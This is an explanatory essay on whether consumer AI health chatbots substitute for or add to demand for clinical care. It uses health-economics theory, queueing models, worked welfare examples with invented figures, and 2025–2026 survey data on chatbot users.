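# Does AI health advice replace clinical care or add to the demand for it?

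## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In health, conversational AI means a chatbot that answers health questions in free text and is built on a large language model (software that learns from very large amounts of text to produce fluent replies). It may be a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, or one made for health. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT alone. Some people who get an answer at home will skip the doctor, while others will see a doctor when they otherwise would not have. It is not yet known which effect is larger, or how much the two help or harm patients and health systems with too few appointments.

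### One symptom, several results

Someone with chest discomfort on a Sunday night might describe it to a chatbot. The hospital emergency department is open, but the family doctor's surgery is closed until morning. Whether the chatbot's answer helps depends on what is causing the discomfort and on what the person would have done without the answer.

Suppose the person's chest pain comes from acid reflux after a late meal, and they were about to drive to hospital. The chatbot asks about the meal, suggests an antacid and lists the warning signs that would mean they should go to hospital. The person stays at home, no worse off, and the hospital has one fewer patient. If the cause were instead a heart attack in its first hour, a person with the same plan who received the same reassurance would also stay at home, and might die.

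The other two results concern someone who would otherwise have gone to bed. If that person is having a heart attack, the chatbot's advice to call an ambulance may save their life. If they only have reflux but the answer lists a heart attack as a possible cause, they may spend the night in a waiting room and come home with an antacid.

| | The advice stops a visit | The advice prompts a visit |
|---|---|---|
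| Care needed | Needed visit avoided: the heart attack patient stays at home | Needed visit prompted: the heart attack patient calls an ambulance |
| Care not needed | Unneeded visit avoided: the reflux patient stays at home | Unneeded visit prompted: the reflux patient goes to hospital |

The left-hand column shows diversions, which are visits that would have happened without the advice but do not happen with it. The right-hand column shows new utilisation, which means visits or other contacts that would not have happened without the new service. Each column has a good cell and a bad one, so a fall or a rise in visits can be either good or bad.

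The table leaves out a fifth result, in which the person would go to hospital with or without the chatbot, but its advice changes how the visit goes. Economists would call this an effect on the within-visit margin (what happens once the patient is in the consultation) rather than the whether-to-visit margin (the decision to seek care at all). One early user told OpenAI that ChatGPT had turned a scattered medical history into a clear timeline, with summaries to hand to a physical therapist. The advice can also change the visit for the worse. In *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), the dentist Andrew Elnazir describes patients who arrive already worried about extensive dental work because of how a chatbot interpreted a photograph of their teeth. Naheed Ali, a physician in the same article, recommends AI for preparing for an appointment and calls it "a poor place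 to end one". Patients who took that advice would use the chatbot only to prepare for visits, but nothing in the products limits them to that use.

### Needed care, and errors in advice

Needed care is care whose expected health benefit to the patient exceeds its full cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in fifty people with a certain kind of chest discomfort is having a heart attack, that prompt treatment is worth £50,000 in health to each such patient, and that a hospital visit costs £400, including staff time, travel and the patient's own time. The expected benefit of a visit is £50,000 divided by fifty, or £1,000, so all fifty people need the visit, although forty-nine of them are not having a heart attack. If the chance were one in five hundred, the expected benefit would be £100, and none of the five hundred would need the visit, including the one having a heart attack. The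 Sunday-night example was imprecise about this. The reflux patient belongs in the bottom row only if the symptoms that night made anything serious very unlikely.

Researchers cannot observe an expected benefit directly, so they rely on clinicians' judgement or on what happened to the patient later, and the two can disagree. *Paging 'Dr. ChatGPT'* (Rossillo), an article from Columbia University's medical school, describes an example. A patient of the kidney specialist Heedeok Han had symptoms of low sodium. She gave ChatGPT a list of her medicines, it recommended stopping one that could cause this side effect, and she stopped it without asking Han. Her sodium had stabilised by her next visit, so judging by the outcome, she did not need to contact him. Han's own view was that it could have ended badly had ChatGPT been wrong, and that answering such a message takes him little time, which implies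 that she did need to contact him.

A second group of terms describes the advice. Triage means sorting patients by urgency, and a disposition is the level of care that a triage service recommends, from self-care to an ambulance. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the case requires, and over-triage is advising more urgent care than it requires.

These errors don't correspond directly to the cells of the table, because their effect depends on what the person was going to do and whether they follow the advice. Someone having a heart attack who is told to see a doctor within the week has been under-triaged. If they were on the way to hospital and turn back, they miss a visit they needed. If they were going to bed anyway, the chatbot has missed a chance to help but has not prevented a visit. Some people will distrust the answer and go to hospital regardless. The rate of wrong advice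 therefore sets some bounds on the possible harm but does not measure how much harm occurs.

"Visit" is a simplification too. If a chatbot leads someone to see the family doctor on Monday instead of going to the emergency department on Sunday, the same advice counts as a diversion for the hospital and new utilisation for the surgery.

### Substitutes, complements and the trouble with totals

AI advice is a substitute for clinical care if easier access to the advice reduces the use of that care. It is a complement if easier access increases the use of clinical care or makes each visit more valuable. A substitute in this sense need not be as good as the care it displaces, and its maker need not have intended it as one. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes the product as "supporting, not replacing" care from clinicians, and Amazon describes its own health assistant in nearly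 the same words. Either product is still a substitute if its answers lead users to stay home instead of seeing a clinician.

The same tool can replace clinical care for some people and add to demand for it from others. Imagine two people with the same discomfort who are both told to ring the doctor in the morning. The first was about to drive in for care and now waits, while the second had planned to ignore the discomfort and now makes a call that would never have happened. The answer lowered one person's estimate of the danger and raised the other's. The effect of the advice therefore depends on the counterfactual, meaning what the same people would have done, and how they would have fared, without it. The counterfactual depends partly on access to care. Han told Rossillo that patients turn to the internet because providers are inaccessible. If a person had no prospect of seeing a doctor,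 the advice can only add a visit or leave things as they were.

This is why a total of visits reveals so little. The change in the total is the sum of the right-hand column less the sum of the left-hand column, and very different sets of four numbers give the same answer. Here are four imaginary towns where the number of visits per month was the same before and after chatbots arrived:

| Town | Needed visits avoided | Needed visits prompted | Unneeded visits avoided | Unneeded visits prompted | Change in total |
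|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chatbots did a lot of good in town A and a lot of harm in town B. Doctors could tell these towns apart by marking each recorded visit as needed or unneeded, since needed visits rose by 30 in A and fell by 30 in B. They still could not tell town C from town D, where chatbots changed nobody's mind. In C, chatbots led 30 people who needed care to stay home and 30 others who needed it to go, so the two groups cancel out in every count of visits. To tell C from D, researchers would have to learn what each person intended to do before the chatbot answered.

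### How conversational AI differs from the older tools

People "without the advice" of an AI can usually still get advice elsewhere, because most of the sources they could consult about a symptom before 2022 are still available.

A web search returns a list of pages. Rossillo explains that the user then has to find the right page, interpret it and apply it to the case, which takes a level of medical literacy that not everyone has. A symptom checker does more of this for the user. It asks fixed or branching questions and always returns a recommended level of care, called a disposition, along with possible conditions. Its designers can check the branches in advance. A telephone triage line, such as NHS 111 in England, also ends in a disposition, but the caller speaks to a person, who can hear shortness of breath.

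Conversational AI takes the question in whatever form the user gives it, asks follow-up questions, and can read a test result or a doctor's note. The user can also argue with it. Nina Suda, an endocrinologist in Rossillo's article, says patients may rephrase a question until they get the answer they want. Her colleague Jason Liebowitz, a rheumatologist, finds that ChatGPT's replies sound more authoritative than Google's results. A reply may also contain no disposition. Someone who asks what causes chest discomfort after eating may use the reply to decide whether to go to hospital, even though they didn't ask about that. This makes a chatbot harder to score than a symptom checker, because its reply can influence the patient's decision without making a recommendation.

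The newer health products also use the user's own records. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), this distinguishes Amazon's assistant from a standard symptom checker. In the Sunday-night case, a chatbot with access to the user's records could take account of an earlier heart attack that the user forgot to mention.

### What is on offer in late 2026

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 for a small group of early users, excluding those in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. In July it opened the feature to adults in the United States on the web, iPhones and iPads. Users can connect medical records and Apple Health data, which ChatGPT uses in its answers. The Android version began to reach American users in the last full week of November (Faisal, *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*, 2026). As of 17 November, there was still no date for other countries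 (Ubergizmo, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms*, 2026).

The restriction matters less than it seems because anyone can ask ordinary ChatGPT a health question without connecting anything. Even among early users who had the separate health space, OpenAI found that more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it. A study that followed only users of dedicated health products would miss much of the advice people get.

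Amazon's assistant, Health AI, is the rival most relevant to whether AI advice substitutes for care or complements it, because Amazon also sells care through One Medical, its chain of primary care practices. Health AI opened to One Medical's members in January 2026, and in March Amazon began extending it to customers of its main shopping site. The assistant explains symptoms and test results, books appointments, and connects users to One Medical clinicians by message or video, at $29 a visit for those without a membership. Eligible members of Prime, Amazon's subscription scheme, get up to five message consultations free. Amazon designed the assistant to refer customers to a human provider whenever it is uncertain about a clinical recommendation. This is a sensible precaution, and it would probably fill the right-hand column of the table with both kinds of visit.

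Microsoft opened a preview of Copilot Health on 29 May, according to DistilINFO's *Microsoft Copilot Health Launches as AI Personal Health Platform*. It had announced the product in March, initially for English-speaking adults in the United States. The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* grouped it with ChatGPT Health and Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare, both from January. Google's Health Coach followed in May at $9.99 a month, as eMarketer's *Google injects Gemini AI coach into revamped health app* reported. It focuses mainly on fitness and sleep, although Google says it can also summarise medical records. Perplexity, an AI search company, had released a health product by March. In November, Apple and OpenEvidence, a clinical AI company, launched a study of how people use conversational AI for health and an accompanying app. The study's subjects include consumer trust and the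 quality of the answers, according to Parduhn (2026) in *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app*.

England's public health system, the National Health Service (NHS), plans to add AI triage to its app to direct patients to a family doctor, a pharmacy or an emergency department. Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, puts its first-year reach at 200,000 people and notes that health leaders question the evidence for it. The full rollout is expected by April 2028, according to GMJ News' *NHS to Deploy AI for Patient Triage in Digital App* (2026). Unlike ChatGPT, this tool will be explicitly intended to give a disposition.

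### Scarce appointments

All of these products arrive in systems where a doctor's time is hard to get. Rossillo writes that some specialties in the United States have waiting lists that run to years, even for patients who live near a provider, and that rural areas have been losing local practices. Amazon speaks of "weeks-long waits for appointments", and Microsoft AI's *Introducing Copilot Health* says that long waits and a shortage of clinicians send people online. Both companies are selling a remedy, so they have reason to exaggerate, but in a Gallup poll that Rossillo cites, 70% of Americans thought that their health care system had major problems or was in a state of crisis. In England the NHS charges patients nothing to see a family doctor, so price does little to limit demand, and care is rationed mainly by waiting times.

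When appointments are scarce, the total number of visits can also hide the fact that AI advice is replacing some care. If every appointment is already taken, a patient who stays at home frees a slot for the next person in the queue, and the practice records as many visits as before.

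## What health economics predicts when appointments are scarce

### The full price of a visit

Even when a health service charges nothing, a visit takes up the patient's time. Economists add the value of that time to the fee and call the total the full price. In *Demand for Health Care among the Urban Poor*, Acton (1976) wrote it as p + wt, where p is the fee, t is the number of hours the visit takes, including travel and waiting, and w is the value of an hour to that patient.

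Around 2010, a medical visit in the United States took an average of 121 minutes, including 37 minutes of travel and 84 minutes in the clinic. Ray and colleagues (2015), in *Opportunity Costs of Ambulatory Medical Care in the United States*, valued that time at $43. Patients also paid an average of $32 out of pocket, according to The American Journal of Managed Care's *What's the Cost of Sitting in the Doctor's Office?* (2015). The full price of a visit was therefore about $75, and the patient's time accounted for more than half of it.

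In Acton's model, demand responds to fees and time costs in proportion to their shares of the total price. On Ray's figures, a 10% rise in time costs would deter somewhat more patients than a 10% rise in fees. Where there is no fee, as with an NHS family doctor, time costs make up the whole price. Acton tested the model on 1968 household surveys from two poor districts of Brooklyn where city clinics were free. People with a longer journey to a free clinic used it less and used private doctors more.

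Economists treat the finding about private doctors as a sign that the two services are substitutes, because people used one more when the full price of the other, in time and money, rose. If the services were complements, people would have used it less. A chatbot takes a few minutes to use and is often free, so it greatly lowers the full price of medical advice. A resulting fall in visits would suggest that chatbots substitute for clinical care, while a rise would suggest that they complement it.

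An older study, *Consumer Demand for Health Information on the Internet*, found that people who faced a higher price for information from health professionals were more likely to look for it online. So the internet competes with doctors as a source of information. But a visit also provides an examination, a prescription or a referral, and someone who has read about their symptom may still need those. A chatbot can also remove some of the travelling and waiting involved in getting care. Amazon's assistant does this by booking appointments and connecting users to clinicians by message, which should make it more of a complement to clinical care.

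### Better information can raise or lower demand

People see a doctor when the benefit they expect is greater than the full price. Advice mostly changes the expected benefit. If the full price is $75, someone with a rash who thinks a visit is worth $20 stays home. If a chatbot then mentions a possible infection and the visit now seems worth $200, they go. A reassuring answer can lower the expected benefit enough to keep someone home. Information should therefore raise the use of care among people who underestimated its benefit and lower it among people who overestimated it. We can't tell from theory which group is larger.

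Kenkel (1990), in *Consumer Health Information and the Demand for Medical Care*, found that better-informed people were more likely to use medical care, but that among those who used it, information was unrelated to the amount. Patients also learn from their doctors, so Kenkel used a method that allowed for influence in both directions. The result suggests that poorly informed people underestimate how much medical care helps. However, the study concerns general health knowledge, which may affect demand for care differently from advice about a current symptom such as chest pain.

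Having a doctor in the family is a closer precedent, since a relative can answer questions about a particular symptom at any hour. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) used Swedish records to measure how often people followed 63 official guidelines on medicines. Doctors and their partners, parents and children followed the guidelines 50.6% of the time, compared with 54.4% for otherwise similar people. The gap was widest for antibiotics, where the guidelines exist mainly to protect the public rather than the individual patient. Finkelstein and colleagues think expertise gives patients the confidence to ignore guidelines they don't believe serve them. It is unclear whether those patients are right, but the antibiotics result suggests that advice can suit the person who receives it and still harm others.

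Two studies disagree about whether having a doctor in the family improves health. Chen, Persson and Polyakova used Swedish medical school lotteries, in which 188 applicants won places and 555 did not, and found large reductions in heart attacks among winners' older relatives within eight years. They also found that mortality was two percentage points lower among doctors' relatives than among lawyers' relatives 25 years after the doctors and lawyers began their studies. Artmann, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw (2019), in *Do Doctors Improve the Health Care of Their Parents?*, used Dutch lotteries with about 22,000 applicants. Winning the first lottery raised an applicant's chance of becoming a doctor by 36 percentage points, but they found no effect on how long the applicants' parents lived.

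They also repeated the comparison with lawyers on Dutch data. Doctors' fathers had lower mortality than lawyers' fathers from the time the child started to study, when the child still knew little medicine. That is good reason to distrust the comparison, since the two kinds of family probably differed already. However, the Dutch lotteries don't quite refute the Swedish figure. Their margin of error for fathers is nearly three percentage points in each direction, so they don't rule out a two-point reduction in deaths. For mothers, a reduction that large falls just outside the margin.

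The Dutch results on the use of care matter more here. Having a child who was a doctor made no detectable difference to parents' total health costs. Fathers were about two percentage points less likely to see a family doctor and about two points more likely to see a specialist, which would suggest that expert advice replaces some family doctor care and adds to demand for specialists. But Artmann and colleagues tested many outcomes, and neither difference is distinguishable from chance after they correct for that. Almost everyone in the Netherlands also has easy access to a family doctor, so a relative's advice rarely had to make up for missing care. Unlike a child who is a doctor, a chatbot has no medical contacts and can't examine anyone, but people may ask it questions they wouldn't bother their child with.

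### Whether people can tell needed care from unneeded care

If patients are good judges of their own needs, they will most readily give up the visits they need least. The best-known evidence on how readily they give up care comes from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which in the 1970s and early 1980s randomly assigned American families to insurance plans that either made care free or charged patients a share of the cost. Manning, Newhouse and Duan found in *Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care* that spending was 31% lower under a plan that covered only catastrophic costs than under free care. They estimated a price elasticity of about −0.2, meaning that a 10% rise in price reduces demand by about 2%.

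Economists traditionally read such a result as a measure of waste, reasoning that people who come only because care is free must value it at less than it costs, or they would have paid for it. This reasoning gives a loss from free care of $291 per person in 1984 dollars, calculated from demand alone, without measuring anyone's health. By the same reasoning, a patient whom a chatbot easily talks out of a visit would have had little to gain from going.

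Baicker, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2015), in *Behavioral Hazard in Health Insurance*, reject this reasoning. People also misuse care by mistake, which Baicker and colleagues call "behavioral hazard". Their earlier working paper (2012) gives examples. Many people with diabetes take their glucose-lowering drugs only sporadically, although the drugs prolong life and cost little. One large trial gave free medicines to people who had recently had a heart attack and would otherwise have paid roughly $10 to $25. The share of patients taking the medicines rose by about five percentage points, and the rate of later heart attacks and similar events fell. The traditional formula counts those free medicines as a small loss to society. When Baicker and colleagues included the health effects, they calculated a gain ten times the size of that loss.

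Price seems to do a poor job of separating patients who need care from those who don't. In a study cited by Baicker and colleagues, charging patients $10 more for cholesterol drugs reduced use about as much among people at high risk as among people at much lower risk. If patients judge their own needs this badly, good advice can help more than it would in the traditional account, which assumes they judge well. Bad advice is also more dangerous, because patients won't reliably notice the error. A chatbot would have difficulty correcting one of the mistakes that Baicker and colleagues describe. People decide whether to seek care partly by how noticeable their symptoms are, but many severe diseases have few noticeable symptoms, and someone who can't feel their high blood pressure is unlikely to ask a chatbot about it.

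### A queue close to its capacity

Patients who change their minds about a visit also change the wait for everyone else. A simple queue shows by how much. Treat a clinic as a single server that can see 100 patients a day on average, and suppose that 95 arrive. They arrive at random, consultations vary in length, and the clinic sees people in order of arrival. Under the standard assumptions for such a queue, the mean time that a patient spends in the system, consultation included, is:

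1 / (capacity − arrivals) = 1 / (100 − 95) = 0.20 days

A queue forms even though the clinic could see five more people a day, because it cannot store spare capacity. If no one comes for half an hour, the clinic loses that time, and when six people then come together, they have to wait. On average, a new arrival finds 19 people already there. Their consultations and the new arrival's own take a hundredth of a day each, so the average time from arrival to the end of the consultation is 0.20 days.

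If chatbots divert 5% of the patients, arrivals fall to 90.25 a day and the mean time falls by about half, to 0.10 days. If chatbots add 3% to demand, arrivals rise to 97.85 a day and the mean time rises to 0.47 days. In a clinic with an eight-hour day, the original 1 hour 36 minutes becomes 49 minutes in the first case and 3 hours 43 minutes in the second. An increase of just over 5% would bring arrivals up to capacity, and the queue would then grow without limit.

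Most of the added waiting falls on other patients. With 95 arrivals a day, each additional patient spends only 0.20 days at the clinic but adds about 3.8 days to the other patients' combined waiting time. At the same clinic with 80 arrivals a day, each additional patient would add 0.2 days. Diverting an unneeded visit therefore saves far more waiting when the clinic is full than when it is quiet.

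The model leaves out several features of real services. Most have more than one doctor, which shortens waits at any given level of use, but waits still rise steeply near capacity. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, calculated the chance of having to wait with 6, 10 and 15 doctors. In each case it stayed modest until the doctors were busy about 80% of the time, then climbed sharply. Visits also differ in length. Chatbots probably divert the simplest problems most easily, and if those take half as long as the average visit, diverting 5% of patients removes only 2.5% of the work. Emergency departments also see patients by urgency rather than order of arrival, so a heart attack is treated at once while patients with sprains and stomach pains wait.

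The model's most serious omission is people who give up on getting an appointment. A three-week wait reflects months of demand straining the practice's capacity rather than one bad morning. The list stops growing only because some people decide it isn't worth joining.

### Freed appointments and the people who take them

Sivey (2016), in *Should I stay or should I go?*, measured how many people give up on care because of the wait, using data on 2.7 million presentations over two years at 38 public emergency departments in Victoria, Australia, where treatment is free. When a patient arrives in immediate danger of death, staff leave the less urgent patients, who then wait longer for reasons unrelated to their own condition. Sivey used these episodes to separate the effect of waiting from everything else that makes a department busy. A 10% longer wait reduced the number of low-urgency patients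 treated by about 2.5%, an elasticity of −0.25, and a number almost equal to that reduction walked out before seeing a doctor. For planned hospital treatment in England, Brindley, Lomas and Siciliani (2023), in *The Effect of Hospital Spending on Waiting Times*, cite earlier studies that found elasticities of around −0.1 or −0.2.

Even responses this weak are enough to refill most of the freed slots when a clinic is near capacity, because the wait changes so much there. In the table, the imaginary clinic's patients have Sivey's elasticity of −0.25, so some come back as the wait falls and others give up as it rises.

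| | Visits per day, if nobody responds to the wait | Mean time in days | Visits per day, if patients respond | Mean time in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | 95.0 | 0.20 | 95.0 | 0.20 |
| 5% diversion | 90.3 | 0.10 | 94.1 | 0.17 |
| 3% new demand | 97.9 | 0.47 | 95.5 | 0.22 |

In the middle row, chatbots divert 4.75 visits a day, and people who had been put off by the wait take about 3.8 of the freed appointments. The clinic's recorded visits would therefore fall by 1%, although chatbots had diverted 5% of the patients. With an elasticity of only −0.1, these people would still take about 2.9 of the appointments. When chatbots instead add 2.85 patients a day, the wait grows and deters about 2.4 others, so total visits hardly change.

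Real health systems seem to behave more like the right-hand side of the table. In a study of American veterans' clinics cited by Brindley and colleagues, 10% more capacity reduced waits for primary care by 2.1%, whereas the same increase would reduce them by two-thirds in the simple queue, where nobody responds to the change. Brindley and colleagues found that 1% more hospital spending in England cut the median wait for an admission by only 0.6 days, from 10.6 weeks, and the estimate was statistically weak. Returning patients are one possible reason for the small effect. Another is that the money didn't produce more treatment, since they found no significant rise in the number of patients treated.

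The value of a diversion then depends on who takes the freed slot. In the traditional account, people who come back when the wait shortens were close to indifferent, so they gain little. Sivey's results give this some support, since patients in the least urgent category responded most to waiting. But people who misjudge their needs may also be wrong to give up, and a diversion does a lot of good if the slot goes to someone with an untreated heart condition. Waiting also doesn't deter everyone equally. *Non-price rationing and the choice of medical care providers* (1987) found that in rural Côte d'Ivoire, where care was free, travel time deterred poorer people much more than richer ones.

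Sivey also found that waiting put off fewer patients at night and at weekends, when most family doctors are closed and patients have nowhere else to go. A chatbot is always available. If patients treat it as an alternative to the emergency department, long waits at those hours should cause more of them to leave than before.

### Adding up the gains and losses

The net welfare effect adds the four cells of the table of outcomes, each at its own value, and then the effect on other patients:

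Net welfare effect = b × (needed visits prompted − needed visits avoided) + c × (unneeded visits avoided − unneeded visits prompted) + q × (fall in total visits)

Here b is the health benefit of a needed visit minus its full cost, c is the full cost of an unneeded visit minus any benefit it brings, and q is the value to other patients of one fewer visit. A complete account would also include changes in what happens during visits and the cost of running the chatbot.

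Our example is an imaginary city where every needed visit is for a heart attack. We judge need by how each case turned out. As before, prompt treatment is worth £50,000 and a visit costs £400, so b is £49,600. Unneeded visits bring no benefit, so c is £400. We set q at £50. All the numbers are invented.

| | Number per month | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed visits avoided | 10 | −£49,600 | −£496,000 |
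| Needed visits prompted | 4 | +£49,600 | +£198,400 |
| Unneeded visits avoided | 1,000 | +£400 | +£400,000 |
| Unneeded visits prompted | 300 | −£400 | −£120,000 |
| Fall in total visits | 706 | +£50 | +£35,300 |
| Net welfare effect | | | +£17,700 |

The chatbots produce a small net gain with ten missed heart attacks. If they missed eleven, the result would be a loss of £31,850. If they missed only four, as many as they caught, the gain would be £315,000. A study that counted the thousand avoided visits perfectly could therefore still mistake a gain for a loss, or a loss for a gain, if it miscounted the missed heart attacks by one.

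The severity of missed cases matters as much as their number. Suppose the needed visits were for an infection, and treating it promptly was worth £1,400, which makes b £1,000. Ten missed infections would leave a gain of £309,300, and a hundred would leave £223,800. So for complaints that are rarely dangerous, a tool could make a fair number of mistakes and still do good.

The value of q depends on what happens to the freed slots. The £400 saved on an unneeded visit includes staff time, which the health service doesn't save if someone else takes the appointment. In that case, q is what the replacement visit is worth to the new patient, minus its cost. If the new patients gain only as much as their visits cost, q is zero, and the month with ten missed heart attacks shows a net loss of £17,600. If each new patient gains £1,000 from a £400 visit, q is £600, and the same month shows a net gain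 of £406,000. When appointments are scarce, the largest term in the sum may be the net benefit to people who never used a chatbot.

### Who gains from which advice

Nobody who builds or pays for a chatbot faces all of these costs and benefits. In the example, a visit is worth its cost if the chance of a heart attack is above 0.8%, or one in 125. A developer has a reason to send people to hospital at a much lower risk than that, because it may have to answer in court for a missed heart attack but pays nothing towards an unneeded visit. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about medical tests in *Directional AI Advice*. They argue that recommending a drug that turns out badly could bring legal trouble, whereas patients and the health system bear the cost of an unnecessary test. The chatbot in their hospital trial favoured tests, which is consistent with this argument. They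 also note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models include protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among their objectives. Competition somewhat limits this caution, because people will stop consulting a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital.

A company that earns a fee for each visit has a second reason to recommend one. Amazon has this incentive when its assistant refers a non-member to a $29 consultation. Xiao models a different conflict, in which an online consultation company decides how many doctors to employ and what share of the loss from errors they must bear. Each doctor either confirms the AI's diagnosis in five minutes, with 90% accuracy, or makes an independent one in ten minutes, with 95% accuracy. With Xiao's chosen figures, doctors diagnose independently only if they bear more than 60% of the loss. The company's best policy is to set their share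 at 40% and employ five doctors who confirm what the AI suggests. The gap between the company's best policy and society's widens as errors become more harmful.

Unlike clinics that charge by the visit, insurers save money whenever a member stays at home, whether or not the member needed the visit. An insurer may pay later for an illness that went untreated, but Baicker and colleagues note that insurers with short time horizons escape much of that cost because members move to other insurers. Members who don't recognise their own mistakes also won't pay extra for a plan that corrects them. An insurer therefore has more reason than an AI developer to make its chatbot reassuring. Although the NHS pays nothing for a patient who dies at home, it bears more of the total cost than any of these companies because it pays for both the visit and the later treatment of anything a missed visit would have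 caught.

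## What users say they do, and the cases that reached the courts

The easiest way to find out how many doctor's visits chatbots prevent or prompt is to ask users what they did. Pollsters in the United States and Britain did so several times between late 2025 and the summer of 2026. Most users said they still saw doctors, but some said they had used AI instead. That second group made up between 3% and 15% of all adults, depending on how the pollster worded the question.

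### What the pollsters asked

West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) reports a survey of 5,660 American adults that the polling company Gallup conducted between 27 October and 22 December 2025. West Health, Gallup's partner in the survey, is a group of non-profit organisations that works on health costs. A quarter of adults had used AI for health information or advice. Those who had done so in the past 30 days were shown twelve possible reasons, and the most common were wanting quick answers and wanting more information, at 71% each. In the same group, 59% said they preferred to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% said they preferred to do it after a visit.

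Those last two figures are the main survey evidence that people use AI alongside care. The first is weaker evidence because someone who prefers to do research before seeing a doctor may then decide not to go. The 56% is stronger because doing research after a visit requires having made one. Nearly half of recent users (46%) also said AI had made them more confident in talking to a provider, which is an effect on the visit itself rather than on whether people go.

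Gallup also found that what AI told them led 14% of recent users to skip a provider visit they would otherwise have made. West Health adds that 84% still saw a provider, which would be a very high share for a single month. The two figures add up to 98%, so they may be the "yes" and "no" answers to one question about skipped visits. If so, the 84% includes people who never planned a visit.

A lower figure from KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, gives some support to that reading. KFF polled 1,343 American adults from 24 February to 2 March 2026 about the past year. Of those who had used AI for advice on their physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor. The other 42% didn't necessarily skip a visit, because someone who asks a chatbot about vitamins may have had no reason to see a doctor. KFF also asked directly about deciding whether to seek care. It found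 that 16% of all adults had used AI to help them decide, more than half of the 29% who had used it for physical health.

For the British survey, the polling company Focaldata questioned over 2,000 people on an online panel from 24 to 30 March 2026, and researchers at King's College London analysed the answers. Pharmacy.biz's *One in seven prefer consulting AI chatbots to seeing doctor* reported that 15% had consulted a chatbot about a health issue instead of arranging an appointment with a GP (family doctor). But only about a fifth of that group said they decided against a consultation after getting the advice. That is about 3% of everyone questioned, or some 60 people. Some of the others presumably saw a GP later, and some may never have meant to see one.

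| Survey | What respondents reported | Share of those asked | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Health | Skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of AI advice | 14% of recent users | About 3.5% |
| KFF | Used AI for physical health in the past year and did not follow up with a doctor | 42% of users | About 12% |
| Pharmacy.biz | Used AI instead of arranging a GP appointment | 15% of adults | 15% |
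| Pharmacy.biz | Did that, and decided against a consultation after the advice | About a fifth of the 15% | About 3% |

The 3.5% figure depends on the assumption that a quarter of adults were recent users. The two questions that mention deciding not to seek clinical care come closest to measuring diversion, and they produced the lowest figures.

A more recent Pew Research Center survey gives people's reasons for using chatbots for health but does not count skipped visits. It questioned 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 (Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Some users wanted to diagnose themselves, which could replace a visit. Others wanted to understand laboratory results or a treatment, which usually means that they had already seen a clinician. Nearly all found the information helpful, but this is weak evidence of quality, because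 people whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured will also find the answer helpful until their illness gets worse.

### Nine million or fourteen million

In Gallup's account of its survey, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese convert the 14% of recent users who skipped a visit into about 14 million American adults. West Health gives the same number, but it doesn't follow from the other figures they publish. Recent users are a quarter of adults, or about 66 million people, and 14% of 66 million is about 9.2 million. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since even 14.5% of 25.5% of adults is less than 10 million. A total of 14 million would require 100 million recent users, or about 38% of adults.

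It is also unclear how recently the people in this quarter had used AI for health. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that they had done so in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese write only that they "have used" it. If the quarter includes people who last did so a year ago, there were fewer than 66 million recent users, and the number who skipped a visit was below nine million.

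Gallup may have counted recent users more broadly than the people in its one-quarter figure. Among recent users, 55% had relied on AI built into web searches, such as the summaries at the top of Google's results, and some people may not think of that as using AI until a pollster lists it. This is a guess, and a KFF survey that Tanatarova cites suggests otherwise. In that survey, 29% of adults used AI chatbots for health information at least monthly, which is much closer to a quarter than to 38%. Unless Gallup publishes a different base, its results support a figure of at most about nine million.

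### People who turn to AI in place of a doctor

Income makes the largest difference. Among recent users with household incomes below $24,000, 32% told Gallup they had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with household incomes of $180,000 or more. In KFF's poll, 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000 said that not being able to afford a provider was a major reason, compared with 19% of all users. Answers also differed by age, with 38% of users under 30 giving not having a regular provider, or not being able to get an appointment, as a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over.

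*Association of Primary Care Access with Health-Related ChatGPT Use* (2025), based on an earlier survey of 2,406 adults between June and August 2023, compared people with and without a regular source of primary care. Those with a regular source had 0.56 times the odds of using ChatGPT for health, after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. They were more likely to use Google, Wikipedia and similar sites, so a general lack of interest in looking things up doesn't explain the difference. But only 11% of the people invited replied, all of them members of a register of research volunteers, and ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time.

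If the cost of care were driving people to AI, uninsured adults should use it more than insured adults. They do for mental health, at 30% against 14%, but KFF found no difference by insurance status for physical health.

People who could not have paid for a visit would not have seen a doctor anyway, so their use of chatbots is not evidence that chatbots are taking poorer patients away from doctors. Chatbots more plausibly replaced visits among the 27% of recent users who did not want to pay for one and the 21% who did not have time to make an appointment, because many of them could have gone. Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week, told Swenson and Sanders that she regularly uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether to take time off for an appointment or keep an eye on the problem. For someone with so little time, a chatbot's estimate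 of the danger can easily sway that decision.

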